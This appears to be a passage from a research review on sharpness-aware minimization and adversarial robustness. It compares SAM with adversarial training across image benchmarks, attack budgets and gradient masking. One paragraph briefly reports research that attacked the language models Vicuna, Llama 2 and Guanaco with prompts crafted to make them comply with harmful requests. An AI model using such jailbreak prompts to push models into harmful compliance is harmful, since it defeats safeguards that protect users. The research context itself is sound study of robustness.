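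This kind of illusion cannot explain most of SAM's measured gain, because SAM still led SGD by 20 points on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which also works on networks with large output scores. Results from PGD alone, such as those for LE-SAM, are less reliable. SAM also seems to achieve flatness differently from rescaling. Baek and colleagues found that SAM shrinks the last layer's weights and features, whereas Walter and colleagues made their networks flat by enlarging the weights.

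### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

If sharpness peaks at the decision boundary, it should fall again on the far side. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) had already observed this in *The Uncanny Valley*. They attacked the same four kinds of network with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 and measured the relative sharpness at every intermediate image. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss on the correct label kept rising. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks again ended in very flat regions.

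The formula for κ̄ explains the pattern. As the attack approaches the boundary, the network's confidence drops and the sum of p(1 − p) grows. Past the boundary, the network becomes more confident in the wrong class and the sum shrinks. A single attack step often stopped in the sharp region, so an experiment with FGSM alone could give the impression that adversarial examples are always sharp.

The flat regions can help detect adversarial images. In a preliminary test on one CIFAR-10 network, a simple threshold on relative sharpness separated clean from adversarial images with 92% accuracy. Accuracy would probably be lower against an attacker who knew about the threshold and searched for misclassified images with ordinary sharpness.

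In the 2024 experiments, adversarial training moved the flat regions farther from the clean inputs. Walter and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-4 adversarially at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked it with 20 steps at 12/255. For training budgets below 4/255, sharpness still rose and then fell during the attack, but it began to fall later. Above 5/255, the attack remained in sharp regions. A stronger attack, with 50 steps at 24/255, reached flat regions in these networks too.

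In their 2025 preprint, Walter and colleagues compare an adversarially trained ResNet with a normally trained one. They report that the flat stretch around each image was about 20 times wider in the adversarially trained network. But the curvature at the images themselves was similar or somewhat higher in that network, at 1.0 against 0.6 in the normally trained one. They attribute this to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence. Ranking the two networks by flatness at clean images would therefore favor the less robust one.

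Walter and colleagues also attacked three language models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, with prompts designed to make them comply with harmful requests. Sharpness rose and then slowly fell for Vicuna. Guanaco showed the same pattern less clearly, and sharpness stayed fairly high for Llama 2. Some individual prompts ended in flatter regions for all three models, but these results are weaker evidence than the image results because the average attack never reached a truly flat region.

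### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Some papers report a clear link between flatness and robustness, but they measure the flatness of a different loss. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, perturb the weights and then attack the images again at the new weights. Their average-case measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell(x+\delta;\,w+\nu)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell(x+\delta;\,w)$$

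averaged over test images. The weight change ν is random, and its size in each layer is at most a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights, up to one half. A worst-case version searches for the most harmful ν instead, within a much smaller range. Because the range grows with the weights, rescaling a network does not change either measure.

Stutz and colleagues compared many adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Networks with a flatter adversarial loss tended to be more robust, and the link was stronger for average-case flatness than for worst-case flatness. Adversarial training often overfits, so robustness keeps improving on training images while getting worse on test images. Within single training runs, the adversarial loss became less flat as the network overfit.

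The largest curvature of the loss was a poor guide to robustness. Rescaling one network to twice its size lowered this curvature from 1,990 to 505, and rescaling it to half its size raised the curvature to 7,936, but neither change affected robustness. The largest curvature also did not correlate with robustness across networks.

Stutz and colleagues say that one "cannot" expect the flatness of the clean loss to correlate with robustness. SAM flattens the clean loss, so their results are not evidence that it makes networks robust. The method most similar to SAM in their comparison is adversarial weight perturbation, which adds SAM's kind of weight change to adversarial training. It flattens the adversarial loss and improves on plain adversarial training.

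A flat adversarial loss doesn't guarantee robustness by itself either. Stutz and colleagues note that the height of the loss also matters. A network that is confidently wrong on every attacked image could have a very high but quite flat adversarial loss. They found the link between flatness and robustness among networks that adversarial training had already made fairly robust.

### Flat minima from data augmentation

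Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, offers another way to compare flatter and sharper networks. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that augmentation flattens the loss if it produces some images very close to the originals. Their proof treats the network as linear in small changes to its weights and inputs. Let J_x and J_w be the matrices of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input and the weights. A weight change can then match any input change of length γ if its length may be as large as

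$$\gamma\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}(J_x)}{\sigma_{\min}(J_w)}$$

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest factors by which the matrices stretch the relevant vectors. The same construction works in the other direction. A network with low loss on all nearby images therefore also has low loss at all the corresponding nearby weights.

To apply to SAM, the argument would have to show that robustness to weight changes implies robustness to image changes. Yoo and Yoon also state this version, but it needs low loss under every weight change up to the required size, and SAM tests only one per batch. It also uses the same linear approximation, which is least reliable for large changes.

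Yoo and Yoon trained WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of augmentation and attacked the networks with PGD. Lower sharpness means a flatter minimum, and the last two columns give robust accuracy:

| Augmentation | Local sharpness | PAC-Bayesian sharpness | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 10.3 | 166.7 | 22.3% | 1.5% |
| AugMix | 7.4 | 116.7 | 29.3% | 0.4% |
| RandAugment | 7.3 | 113.7 | 23.7% | 0.1% |
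| PixMix | 9.2 | 105.3 | 34.8% | 0.5% |
| DeepAugment | 11.1 | 66.9 | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| StyleAugment | 19.8 | 122.8 | 8.9% | 0.0% |

The three networks with lower local sharpness than the baseline were also more robust under the ℓ2 attack, and the two with higher local sharpness were less robust. Within the flatter group, however, the network trained with RandAugment had the flattest minimum but gained the least robustness. By the PAC-Bayesian measure, which comes from a theory of accuracy on new data, DeepAugment was by far the flattest, although its robust accuracy was less than half the baseline's. Under the ℓ∞ attack, every augmented network did slightly worse than the baseline, and all six networks had robust accuracy close to zero.

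On Tiny ImageNet, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix again produced flatter minima than the baseline, but their ℓ2 robust accuracy was 1.0 to 5.7 points lower. Only DeepAugment improved robust accuracy, by 5.0 points.

Augmentation changes the training images as well as the flatness, so these networks do not isolate the effect of either. They do show that a flatter minimum can come with lower robust accuracy, and that the relationship between flatness and robustness can depend on the flatness measure, the attack and the dataset. SAM's gains in robust accuracy are much more consistent, which suggests that they depend on how SAM flattens the loss and not on flatness alone. One could test this by training networks with SGD and SAM, matching their relative flatness by rescaling the last layer, and running AutoAttack on both. Rescaling does not change the predictions, so any remaining difference in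 robust accuracy would have to come from something that relative flatness does not measure.

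## Why adversarial training gives much more robustness

SAM trains only on clean images, so any protection against altered ones is a by-product. Adversarial training directly lowers the loss on altered images and gives much more robustness, even at the small attack budgets where SAM helps most. Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both accept this but still propose SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most. Their results support this in a narrow sense on CIFAR-100 and hardly at all on CIFAR-10.

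### The gap at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255

Zhang and colleagues compared SAM with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 32/255, in percent. SAM's radius is 0.4 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.5 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean, SAM | Clean, AT | AutoAttack, SGD | AutoAttack, SAM | AutoAttack, AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 89.2 | 31.7 | 51.8 | 84.8 |
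| CIFAR-100 | 78.7 | 64.2 | 11.4 | 25.4 | 57.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.7 | 41.6 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 32.8 |

SAM closes 38% of the robustness gap between SGD and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, 30% on CIFAR-100 and 26% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network keeps 95% of its correct classifications under attack, while the SAM network keeps 55%.

Adversarial training also gives more robustness than SAM against StAdv, the attack that shifts pixels, although neither method used StAdv in training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 80.4% with adversarial training and 54.9% with SAM.

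Adversarial training gives lower clean accuracy than SAM, by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10, 14.5 on CIFAR-100 and 16.1 on Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues call such losses "unaffordable in practical deployment". But much of the loss comes from training these networks against perturbations four times as large as those in the test.

### Adversarial training at smaller budgets

Wei and colleagues also trained networks adversarially at smaller budgets. Robust accuracy here is under ten steps of PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, and all figures are percentages:

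| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.6 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 21.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 78.0 | 27.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 95.5 | 58.8 | 78.5 | 31.3 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 64.4 | 78.7 | 36.2 |
| AT, ℓ2 16/255 | 94.5 | 84.5 | 74.8 | 57.7 |
| AT, ℓ2 32/255 | 93.7 | 86.7 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| AT, ℓ2 64/255 | 92.7 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 60.7 |
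| AT, ℓ2 128/255 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 67.4 | 60.4 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 16/255 and SAM at ρ = 0.4 differ in clean accuracy by 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs, but adversarial training has 20.1 points higher robust accuracy. SAM at ρ = 0.1 has 1.1 points higher clean accuracy than the same adversarially trained network, but its robust accuracy is 28.2 points lower. SAM is therefore a sensible substitute on CIFAR-10 only for someone who values one point of clean accuracy more than 28 points of robust accuracy against small attacks.

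The case for SAM is stronger on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training at 16/255 has 21.5 points more robust accuracy than SAM at ρ = 0.4, but its clean accuracy is 3.9 points lower than SAM's and 2.1 points lower than SGD's. Wei and colleagues recommend SAM when clean accuracy must not fall and computation must not rise much. If the first condition is read strictly, SAM is the better choice here. Someone willing to accept lower clean accuracy would gain about 5.5 points of robust accuracy over SAM for each point of clean accuracy lost.

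PGD probably understates the benefit of adversarial training. When Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, the network adversarially trained at 16/255 reached 57.9% robust accuracy, against 25.4% for SAM at ρ = 0.4. This 32.5-point gain came with a 4.4-point drop in clean accuracy. They published no AutoAttack results for small-budget adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

Training at a larger budget than the attack's can even lower robust accuracy, because at some point the extra mistakes on clean images outweigh the extra protection. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues' network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 had 72.1% clean accuracy and 58.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. The one trained at 8/255 had 58.3% clean accuracy and 52.4% under AutoAttack.

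Both papers note that even an ℓ∞ training budget of 1/255 lowers clean accuracy, by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on CIFAR-100. This budget is larger than it looks, because changing all 3,072 values in an image by 1/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 55/255, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 16/255.

SAM does match small-budget adversarial training against Pixle, the attack that rearranges pixels. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under Pixle was very low with both methods, at 8.1% for SAM with ρ = 0.5 and 5.7% for adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 16/255.

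Neither paper trained at ℓ2 budgets below 16/255. A smaller budget would probably recover some clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it may never reach SAM's 78.7%, because a budget of zero is standard training, which gets 76.9%. Combining SAM with a very small input perturbation might reach it, and seems the most useful experiment for anyone who wants both clean accuracy and robustness.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on network size and the amount of training data. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack with 98 CIFAR-10 entries at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. One of the strongest, from 2023, has 93.3% clean accuracy and 71.1% robust accuracy. It is much larger than PreActResNet-18 and was trained with 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. A SAM-trained network of that size, with the same data, would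 presumably also do better on clean images, so the trade-off has not necessarily disappeared. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which adds a component to adversarially trained networks, still reports a modest further drop in clean accuracy and describes it as common.

### Training cost

The second condition for preferring SAM is computation. With ten-step PGD, adversarial training costs about five times as much as SAM.

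However, adversarial training does not need ten steps. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used a single FGSM step from a random starting point. For each batch, their algorithm

1. shifts every input value by a random amount between −ε and ε,
2. takes one gradient-sign step of 1.25ε and clips the total change to the budget,
3. updates the weights on the resulting images.

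Single-step adversarial training takes two passes of backpropagation, the same as SAM. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Wong and colleagues used it to train a PreActResNet-18 to 46.1% robust accuracy in 12 minutes on a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. Both models were tested against 50 steps of PGD with ten random restarts. On ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs, the single-step method reached 43.4% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 60.9% clean accuracy after 12 hours on four cards.

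Single-step training can fail abruptly. Accuracy under PGD collapses to 0% if the perturbation starts from zero instead of a random point, or if the step is 2ε. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting, because the network learns to resist only the single-step attack. They detected it by running PGD on a few training images during training, and stopped when PGD accuracy on them fell.

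The danger of single-step training grows with the perturbation budget. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), N-FGSM, a newer single-step method, had 22.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at the smallest of four budgets, close to the 23.8% of ten-step training. At the largest budget, N-FGSM had 0% and ten-step training had 4.1%. Single-step training should therefore be fairly safe at the very small budgets where it would compete with SAM, though neither Wei and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried it. Zhang and colleagues note that some accelerated versions of SAM are even faster, which is a modest advantage.

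### Causes of the gap

The most obvious cause is that SAM's objective never asks for the right label on a perturbed image. To a first approximation, the two methods add these penalties to the ordinary loss:

$$\text{AT:}\;\; \frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x \ell_i\|_* \qquad\qquad \text{SAM:}\;\; \rho\,\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_w \ell_i\Big\|_2$$

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i, and ‖·‖_* is the same dual norm as in the margin of a linear classifier. Adversarial training directly penalises the slope of the loss with respect to the input, which an attacker uses to increase the loss. SAM penalises the slope with respect to the weights, and the input slope tends to fall with it but does not have to.

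The difference is greatest on images that the network classifies confidently. Suppose the network assigns a 99.99% probability to "cat" for a photograph of a cat, but a small change within the training budget would make it classify the photograph as a dog. The slope of the loss with respect to the cat score is 0.0001 on the clean photograph, so the image hardly affects ordinary training. SAM changes this only if its shared weight perturbation disturbs the network's output for that photograph. Adversarial training evaluates the loss on the altered photograph, where the cat probability is at most one half and the slope is therefore at least 0.5, or 5,000 times as large.

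Wei and colleagues' small-budget results come close to a direct test. With the same network and schedule on CIFAR-10, perturbing the images by up to 16/255 raised robust accuracy by 32.8 points over SGD, while perturbing the weights at ρ = 0.4 raised it by 12.7. But adversarial training also gives each image its own perturbation, whereas SAM uses one for the whole batch. The comparison therefore combines the effect of perturbing inputs instead of weights with the effect of perturbing each example individually, and no published experiment separates the two.

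SAM also spreads its perturbation over all the layers. The first layer of PreActResNet-18 has 1,728 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. If every weight moved by the same amount, a perturbation of length 0.4 would have a length of only 0.005 in the first layer. Gradients vary widely between layers, so the real figure could be much larger, and changes in later layers can also have some of the same effects as an attack. The claim that this spread contributes to SAM's lower robustness is an inference. One could test it by training with SAM perturbing only the early layers and then attacking the network.

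A larger ρ would strengthen SAM's perturbation, but the loss of clean accuracy limits how large ρ can be. If robust and clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 kept changing at the rate seen between ρ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, SAM would match the 57.9% robust accuracy of small-budget adversarial training at a ρ of about 1.1. Its clean accuracy would then be about 72.5%, compared with 74.3% for adversarial training. This extrapolation is crude, but it gives no reason to expect that a larger ρ would let SAM match adversarial training's robustness without losing clean accuracy.

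The number of attack steps explains little of adversarial training's advantage. At 8/255, Wong and colleagues' single-step training came within five points of seven-step training, so most of the advantage does not come from searching more carefully for the worst perturbation.

### Perturbing both weights and inputs

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) combines the two methods. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, minimise

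$$\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(w+v;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

where v_l is the change to the weights w_l of layer l. Each image has its own δ_i, but the whole batch shares v. The algorithm first finds the adversarial images with PGD, then takes one gradient step on the weights to raise the loss on those images. It computes the update at the perturbed weights and applies it to the original ones, as SAM does. Unlike SAM's single radius, γ limits the change in each layer relative to the size of that layer's weights. The extra step adds about 8% to the training time.

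Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give AutoAttack accuracy for all four combinations of clean or perturbed inputs and weights:

| Training inputs | Weights not perturbed | Weights perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.7% (SGD) | 51.8% (SAM, ρ = 0.4) |
| Perturbed, ℓ2 128/255 | 84.8% (AT) | 86.3% (AWP) |

Weight perturbation adds 20.1 points of robust accuracy when the inputs are clean but only 1.5 when they are perturbed. With ℓ∞ training at 8/255, it adds 0.6 points, from 79.5% to 80.1%, and lowers clean accuracy from 84.5% to 82.0%. Adversarial training therefore seems to already provide most of the robustness that SAM gives against these small attacks.

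Part of the drop is a ceiling effect, because adversarial training leaves few successful attacks to prevent. Among images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, AutoAttack changes the answer on 66% with SGD, 45% with SAM, 4.9% with adversarial training and 3.8% with AWP. By this measure, weight perturbation prevents about a third of successful attacks on its own and about a quarter when added to adversarial training. Input perturbation prevents more than 90%, with or without weight perturbation. The comparison is also imperfect because SAM and AWP measure the size of their weight changes differently.

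Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) has more room to help against harder attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Wu and colleagues found that an adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 had 84% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43% on test images after 200 passes over the data. AWP narrowed this gap, raising robust test accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7% under 20 steps of PGD. But when each method's best checkpoint was used, the gain was only 2.6 points, from 52.8% to 55.4%. Much of AWP's benefit therefore comes from preventing overfitting, which early stopping also does. On a larger network, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.6% to 54.0%.

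Wu and colleagues also varied the weight perturbation. Using five or ten steps to find it instead of one made almost no difference. Random weight changes, even much larger ones, hardly helped. With γ = 0.02, the adversarial loss was flatter than at any smaller setting, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images because the network could no longer fit the data well. SAM with a very large ρ would probably have the same problem.

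### Segmentation and text

In two of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SAM nearly matches adversarial training. The first is segmentation on the Stanford background dataset, where the best score under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 was 58.7 with SAM and 59.0 with adversarial training. SAM scored much higher on clean images, at 64.8 against 59.9. Adversarial training at 2/255 or more did worse than SAM on both clean and attacked images.

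The gap is small because the attack does little damage, even to the SGD network, which loses only 6.7 points. The SAM network loses 6.1 points. The adversarially trained network is much less sensitive to the attack, losing just 0.9 points, but it starts from a lower score.

On VOC2012, where the attack does far more damage, the gap is wide again. SAM's best score under attack was 40.4, while adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 64/255 reached 56.9. Adversarial training had the lower clean score, 60.3 against SAM's 68.6.

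The other case is text. Zhang and colleagues trained DistilBERT with added examples from one word-replacement attack at a time, then tested it against two attacks. Lower success rates are better for the defender:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PSO success rate | IGA success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 84.4% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| SAM | 84.6% | 17.1% | 74.5% |
| AT with PSO examples | 83.8% | 16.9% | 86.8% |
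| AT with IGA examples | 84.0% | 22.1% | 71.7% |
| AT with TextFooler examples | 83.6% | 21.1% | 72.9% |

Adversarial training works best against the attack used to generate its training examples, and SAM comes within 0.2 points of that result on PSO and 2.8 on IGA. Training on PSO examples made the model slightly more vulnerable to IGA than standard training did. SAM helped against both attacks and had the lowest average attack success rate, which makes it attractive when the defender does not know which attack to expect.

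The adversarial training used here for text is weaker than the kind used for images. It adds examples with word replacements that a particular search found, which is closer to data augmentation than to minimising the loss at the worst change within a budget. SAM may look competitive on text largely because adversarial training is weaker there.

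## What happens as attacks grow larger or better optimised

An attack becomes stronger if it has a larger budget, which allows bigger changes to the image and so more adversarial examples, or if it searches better and finds more of the adversarial examples already within its budget. On CIFAR-10, SAM's advantage over standard training disappears well before the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. At small budgets, the advantage remains when the attack searches better.

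### Larger budgets

Wei and colleagues attacked each network with ten-step PGD at two budgets per norm. The table lists the attacks from least to most damaging. SAM's radius is 0.4, and accuracies are in percent.

| Attack budget | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | Gain | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 16/255 | 76.1 | 84.0 | 7.9 | 44.5 | 57.0 | 12.5 |
| ℓ2 32/255 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 12.7 | 21.2 | 36.2 | 15.0 |
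| ℓ∞ 1/255 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 16.5 | 13.6 | 28.3 | 14.7 |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 8.9 | 15.6 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

SAM's gain in robust accuracy over SGD first rises and then falls as the attacks do more damage. Every correctly classified image lies some distance from its nearest adversarial example, and robust accuracy is the share of images for which this distance exceeds the attack budget. SAM therefore gains only on images whose distance it raises from below the budget to above it. At ℓ2 16/255, the SGD network already classifies three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, so SAM can improve the result on few others. At ℓ∞ 2/255, most images lie so close to an adversarial example that the distance SAM adds does not bring them above the budget.

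The ratio between the two accuracies can be misleading, because it keeps rising while the difference between them shrinks. On CIFAR-100, the SAM network is 1.3 times as accurate as the SGD network under the mildest attack and 3.8 times as accurate under the harshest, where its accuracy is still only 6.5%, compared with 1.7% for SGD.

SAM's benefit fades at smaller attack sizes when its weight-perturbation radius ρ is smaller. With ρ = 0.2, SAM gains 9.3 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of size 1/255, but only 1.3 points at 2/255.

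Wang and colleagues describe LE-SAM, their variant of SAM, as more robust than SAM "especially facing stronger attacks", because its lead is larger under the ℓ∞ attack than under the milder ℓ2 attack. But both attacks used small budgets, so it is unclear whether the lead would hold at larger ones.

### The tolerated budget

One can also express SAM's gain as the extra budget that a network tolerates at the same accuracy. The following estimate is not in Wei and colleagues' paper. On CIFAR-10, the SGD network has 39.6% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 1/255. The SAM network's accuracy falls from 56.1% at 1/255 to 15.6% at 2/255. If it falls in a straight line, it passes 39.6% at a budget, in units of 1/255, of

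$$1+\frac{56.1-39.6}{56.1-15.6} \approx 1.41$$

SAM therefore stretches the tolerated budget by a factor of about 1.4. The same calculation gives 1.7 on CIFAR-100.

Drawing a straight line between two measurements is crude, and the estimated factor depends on which measurement one starts from. The SAM network has 15.6% accuracy at 2/255, and a straight line for the SGD network reaches 15.6% at 1.78/255, a factor of only 1.12. Robust accuracy probably falls steeply and then levels off near zero, so a straight line is too high between its ends, which makes 1.41 an overestimate and 1.12 an underestimate. If accuracy instead falls by a constant proportion per unit of budget, the two estimates become 1.27 and 1.23. A factor between 1.2 and 1.4 seems reasonable for CIFAR-10.

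Suppose SAM stretched every image's distance by the same factor s. Writing R(ε) for robust accuracy at budget ε, this would mean

$$R_{\text{SAM}}(\epsilon) \approx R_{\text{SGD}}(\epsilon/s)$$

With s = 1.4, a SAM network attacked at 8/255 would do about as well as an SGD network attacked at 5.7/255. If the SGD network has almost no robust accuracy left at 5.7/255, the SAM network would have almost none at 8/255.

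### Tests at the usual budgets

Researchers usually compare defences at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. Crawford and colleagues tested SAM at the ℓ∞ budget, so its failure there is a measurement and not just an extrapolation. They attacked ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, with 100 steps of targeted PGD. SAM's radius was 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on SVHN. Robust accuracies, in percent, were:

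| ℓ∞ budget | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | SVHN, SGD | SVHN, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 79.1 | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 47.7 | 64.0 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 17.5 | 29.4 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

On CIFAR-10, SAM's gain shrinks from 12.6 points at 1/255 to 3.8 at 3/255 and zero at 5/255. Crawford and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, but at 8/255 a stronger attack could lower the SAM network's accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Their adversarially trained network had 61.6% robust accuracy at this budget. By linear interpolation, the adversarially trained network tolerates a budget about seven times as large as the SGD network does.

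SAM still helps on SVHN at 8/255 because the SGD network fails at larger perturbations there than on CIFAR-10. The gain is 16.3 points at 3/255, 11.9 at 5/255 and 4.3 at 8/255. If accuracy falls by a constant proportion between measurements, the SAM network tolerates perturbations about 1.25 times as large as the SGD network does, a ratio similar to that on CIFAR-10. The 4.3-point gain is less certain than the collapse on CIFAR-10, since a stronger attack might remove most of it.

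Results at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 imply that SAM gives little robustness at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 2/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 111/255, so every attack within the ℓ∞ budget is also within the ℓ2 budget. Wei and colleagues' SAM networks therefore have at most 15.6% robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 and at most 6.5% on CIFAR-100. The true figures are probably much lower, because the ℓ2 budget also allows many perturbations that the ℓ∞ budget does not.

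### Why larger attacks get past SAM

Crawford and colleagues propose that SAM removes one kind of weakness and leaves another almost unchanged. Some adversarial examples change non-robust features, which predict the label but are easy to alter. Others exploit blind spots specific to one trained network, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs.

Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, but from different random starting weights. These sibling networks should rely on much the same features but have different blind spots. The researchers measured how far an attack shifted the siblings' average prediction, and divided this by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the attack shifts the siblings' predictions about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means it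 hardly affects them.

Bugs are common only in small attacks. With a perturbation size of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of the successful attacks on the SGD network scored below 0.1, compared with 27.8% for the SAM network. At 8/255, the share was 0.2% for both.

Combining these shares with the robust accuracies gives a rough count of successful attacks, if we treat every misclassified image as one. At 1/255, bugs fool the SGD network on about 21 of every 100 test images and the SAM network on about 6. Other adversarial examples fool the SGD network on 12 and the SAM network on 15, so SAM's whole gain comes from being fooled by fewer bugs.

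At 3/255, SAM still cuts the number of images lost to bugs from 38 to 15, but the number lost to other adversarial examples rises from 58 to 78. With this budget the attacker can change non-robust features in most images, so when SAM removes a bug, the attack usually just finds a different kind of adversarial example.

Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around a few adversarial examples and found it much sharper around bugs than around the others. This makes it plausible that a method that flattens the loss would remove bugs in particular, although the plots vary the image and SAM flattens the loss in the weights.

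### Better searches within the same budget

Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks on the same networks, which shows how SAM's gain changes as attacks become better optimised. SAM's radius is again 0.4, and accuracies are in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | Gain | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 | 30.9 | 41.8 | 10.9 |
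| PGD, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 37.9 | 56.4 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 29.5 | 16.2 |
| FAB, ℓ2 32/255 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 30.0 | 13.1 |
| PGD, ℓ2 32/255 | 41.5 | 58.6 | 17.1 | 17.0 | 31.8 | 14.8 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 | 31.7 | 51.8 | 20.1 | 11.4 | 25.4 | 14.0 |

Testing with FGSM alone would have missed most of SAM's gain on CIFAR-10. The gain nearly triples when ten steps of PGD replace FGSM's single step. With ρ = 0.1, SAM has no advantage under FGSM but an 8.3-point advantage under PGD.

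This is probably because the loss changes more smoothly with the image in SAM networks. If the loss were linear in the image, FGSM's single step would be the best possible attack, and PGD could not improve on it. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowers accuracy by 25.5 points more than FGSM does on the SGD network, by 13.2 more on the SAM network, and by only 0.1 more on the network trained adversarially at ℓ∞ 8/255. The gradient at the clean image therefore predicts how the loss changes across the perturbation budget better in the SAM network than in the SGD network. The argument that flat weights lead to robustness relies on the premise that a small input gradient stays small as the image changes, and these results give that premise some support.

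Switching from PGD to AutoAttack at the same ℓ2 budget raises SAM's gain on CIFAR-10 from 17.1 to 20.1 points but lowers it on CIFAR-100 from 14.8 to 14.0. On CIFAR-10, the gain is larger under AutoAttack than under PGD at all four radii from 0.1 to 0.4.

The two datasets differ for the same reason that the gain rises and falls with the budget. A better-optimised attack lowers the accuracy of both networks, much as a larger budget does. On CIFAR-10, the SGD network is still accurate enough for the gap to widen. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under PGD is already down to 17.0%, about where a more damaging attack starts to shrink the gap.

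### Gradient masking

Better optimised attacks matter because a weaker attack can miss adversarial examples within the budget, making a network appear robust when it is not. This happens under gradient masking, where the network's gradients do not lead to those examples, as in the networks that Walter and colleagues rescaled. If SAM only masked gradients, its apparent gain in robustness would be a measurement error.

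Several results count against this as the whole explanation:

- At 8/255, PGD fooled Crawford and colleagues' SAM network on more than 99% of the images. The gradients must have been usable on nearly all of them.
- SAM kept its lead under AutoAttack, which does not rely on gradients alone.
- AutoAttack lowered accuracy by a smaller proportion on SAM networks than on SGD networks. Relative to PGD, the fall on CIFAR-10 was 12% for SAM and 24% for SGD. On CIFAR-100 it was 20% for SAM and 33% for SGD.

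If PGD had missed adversarial examples mainly on SAM networks, the proportions would be reversed. Masking may inflate the measured robustness of the SGD network more. Baek and colleagues observed smaller last-layer weights and features with SAM, which should keep the cross-entropy gradient larger and so make PGD more effective against SAM networks, though nobody seems to have checked this link directly.

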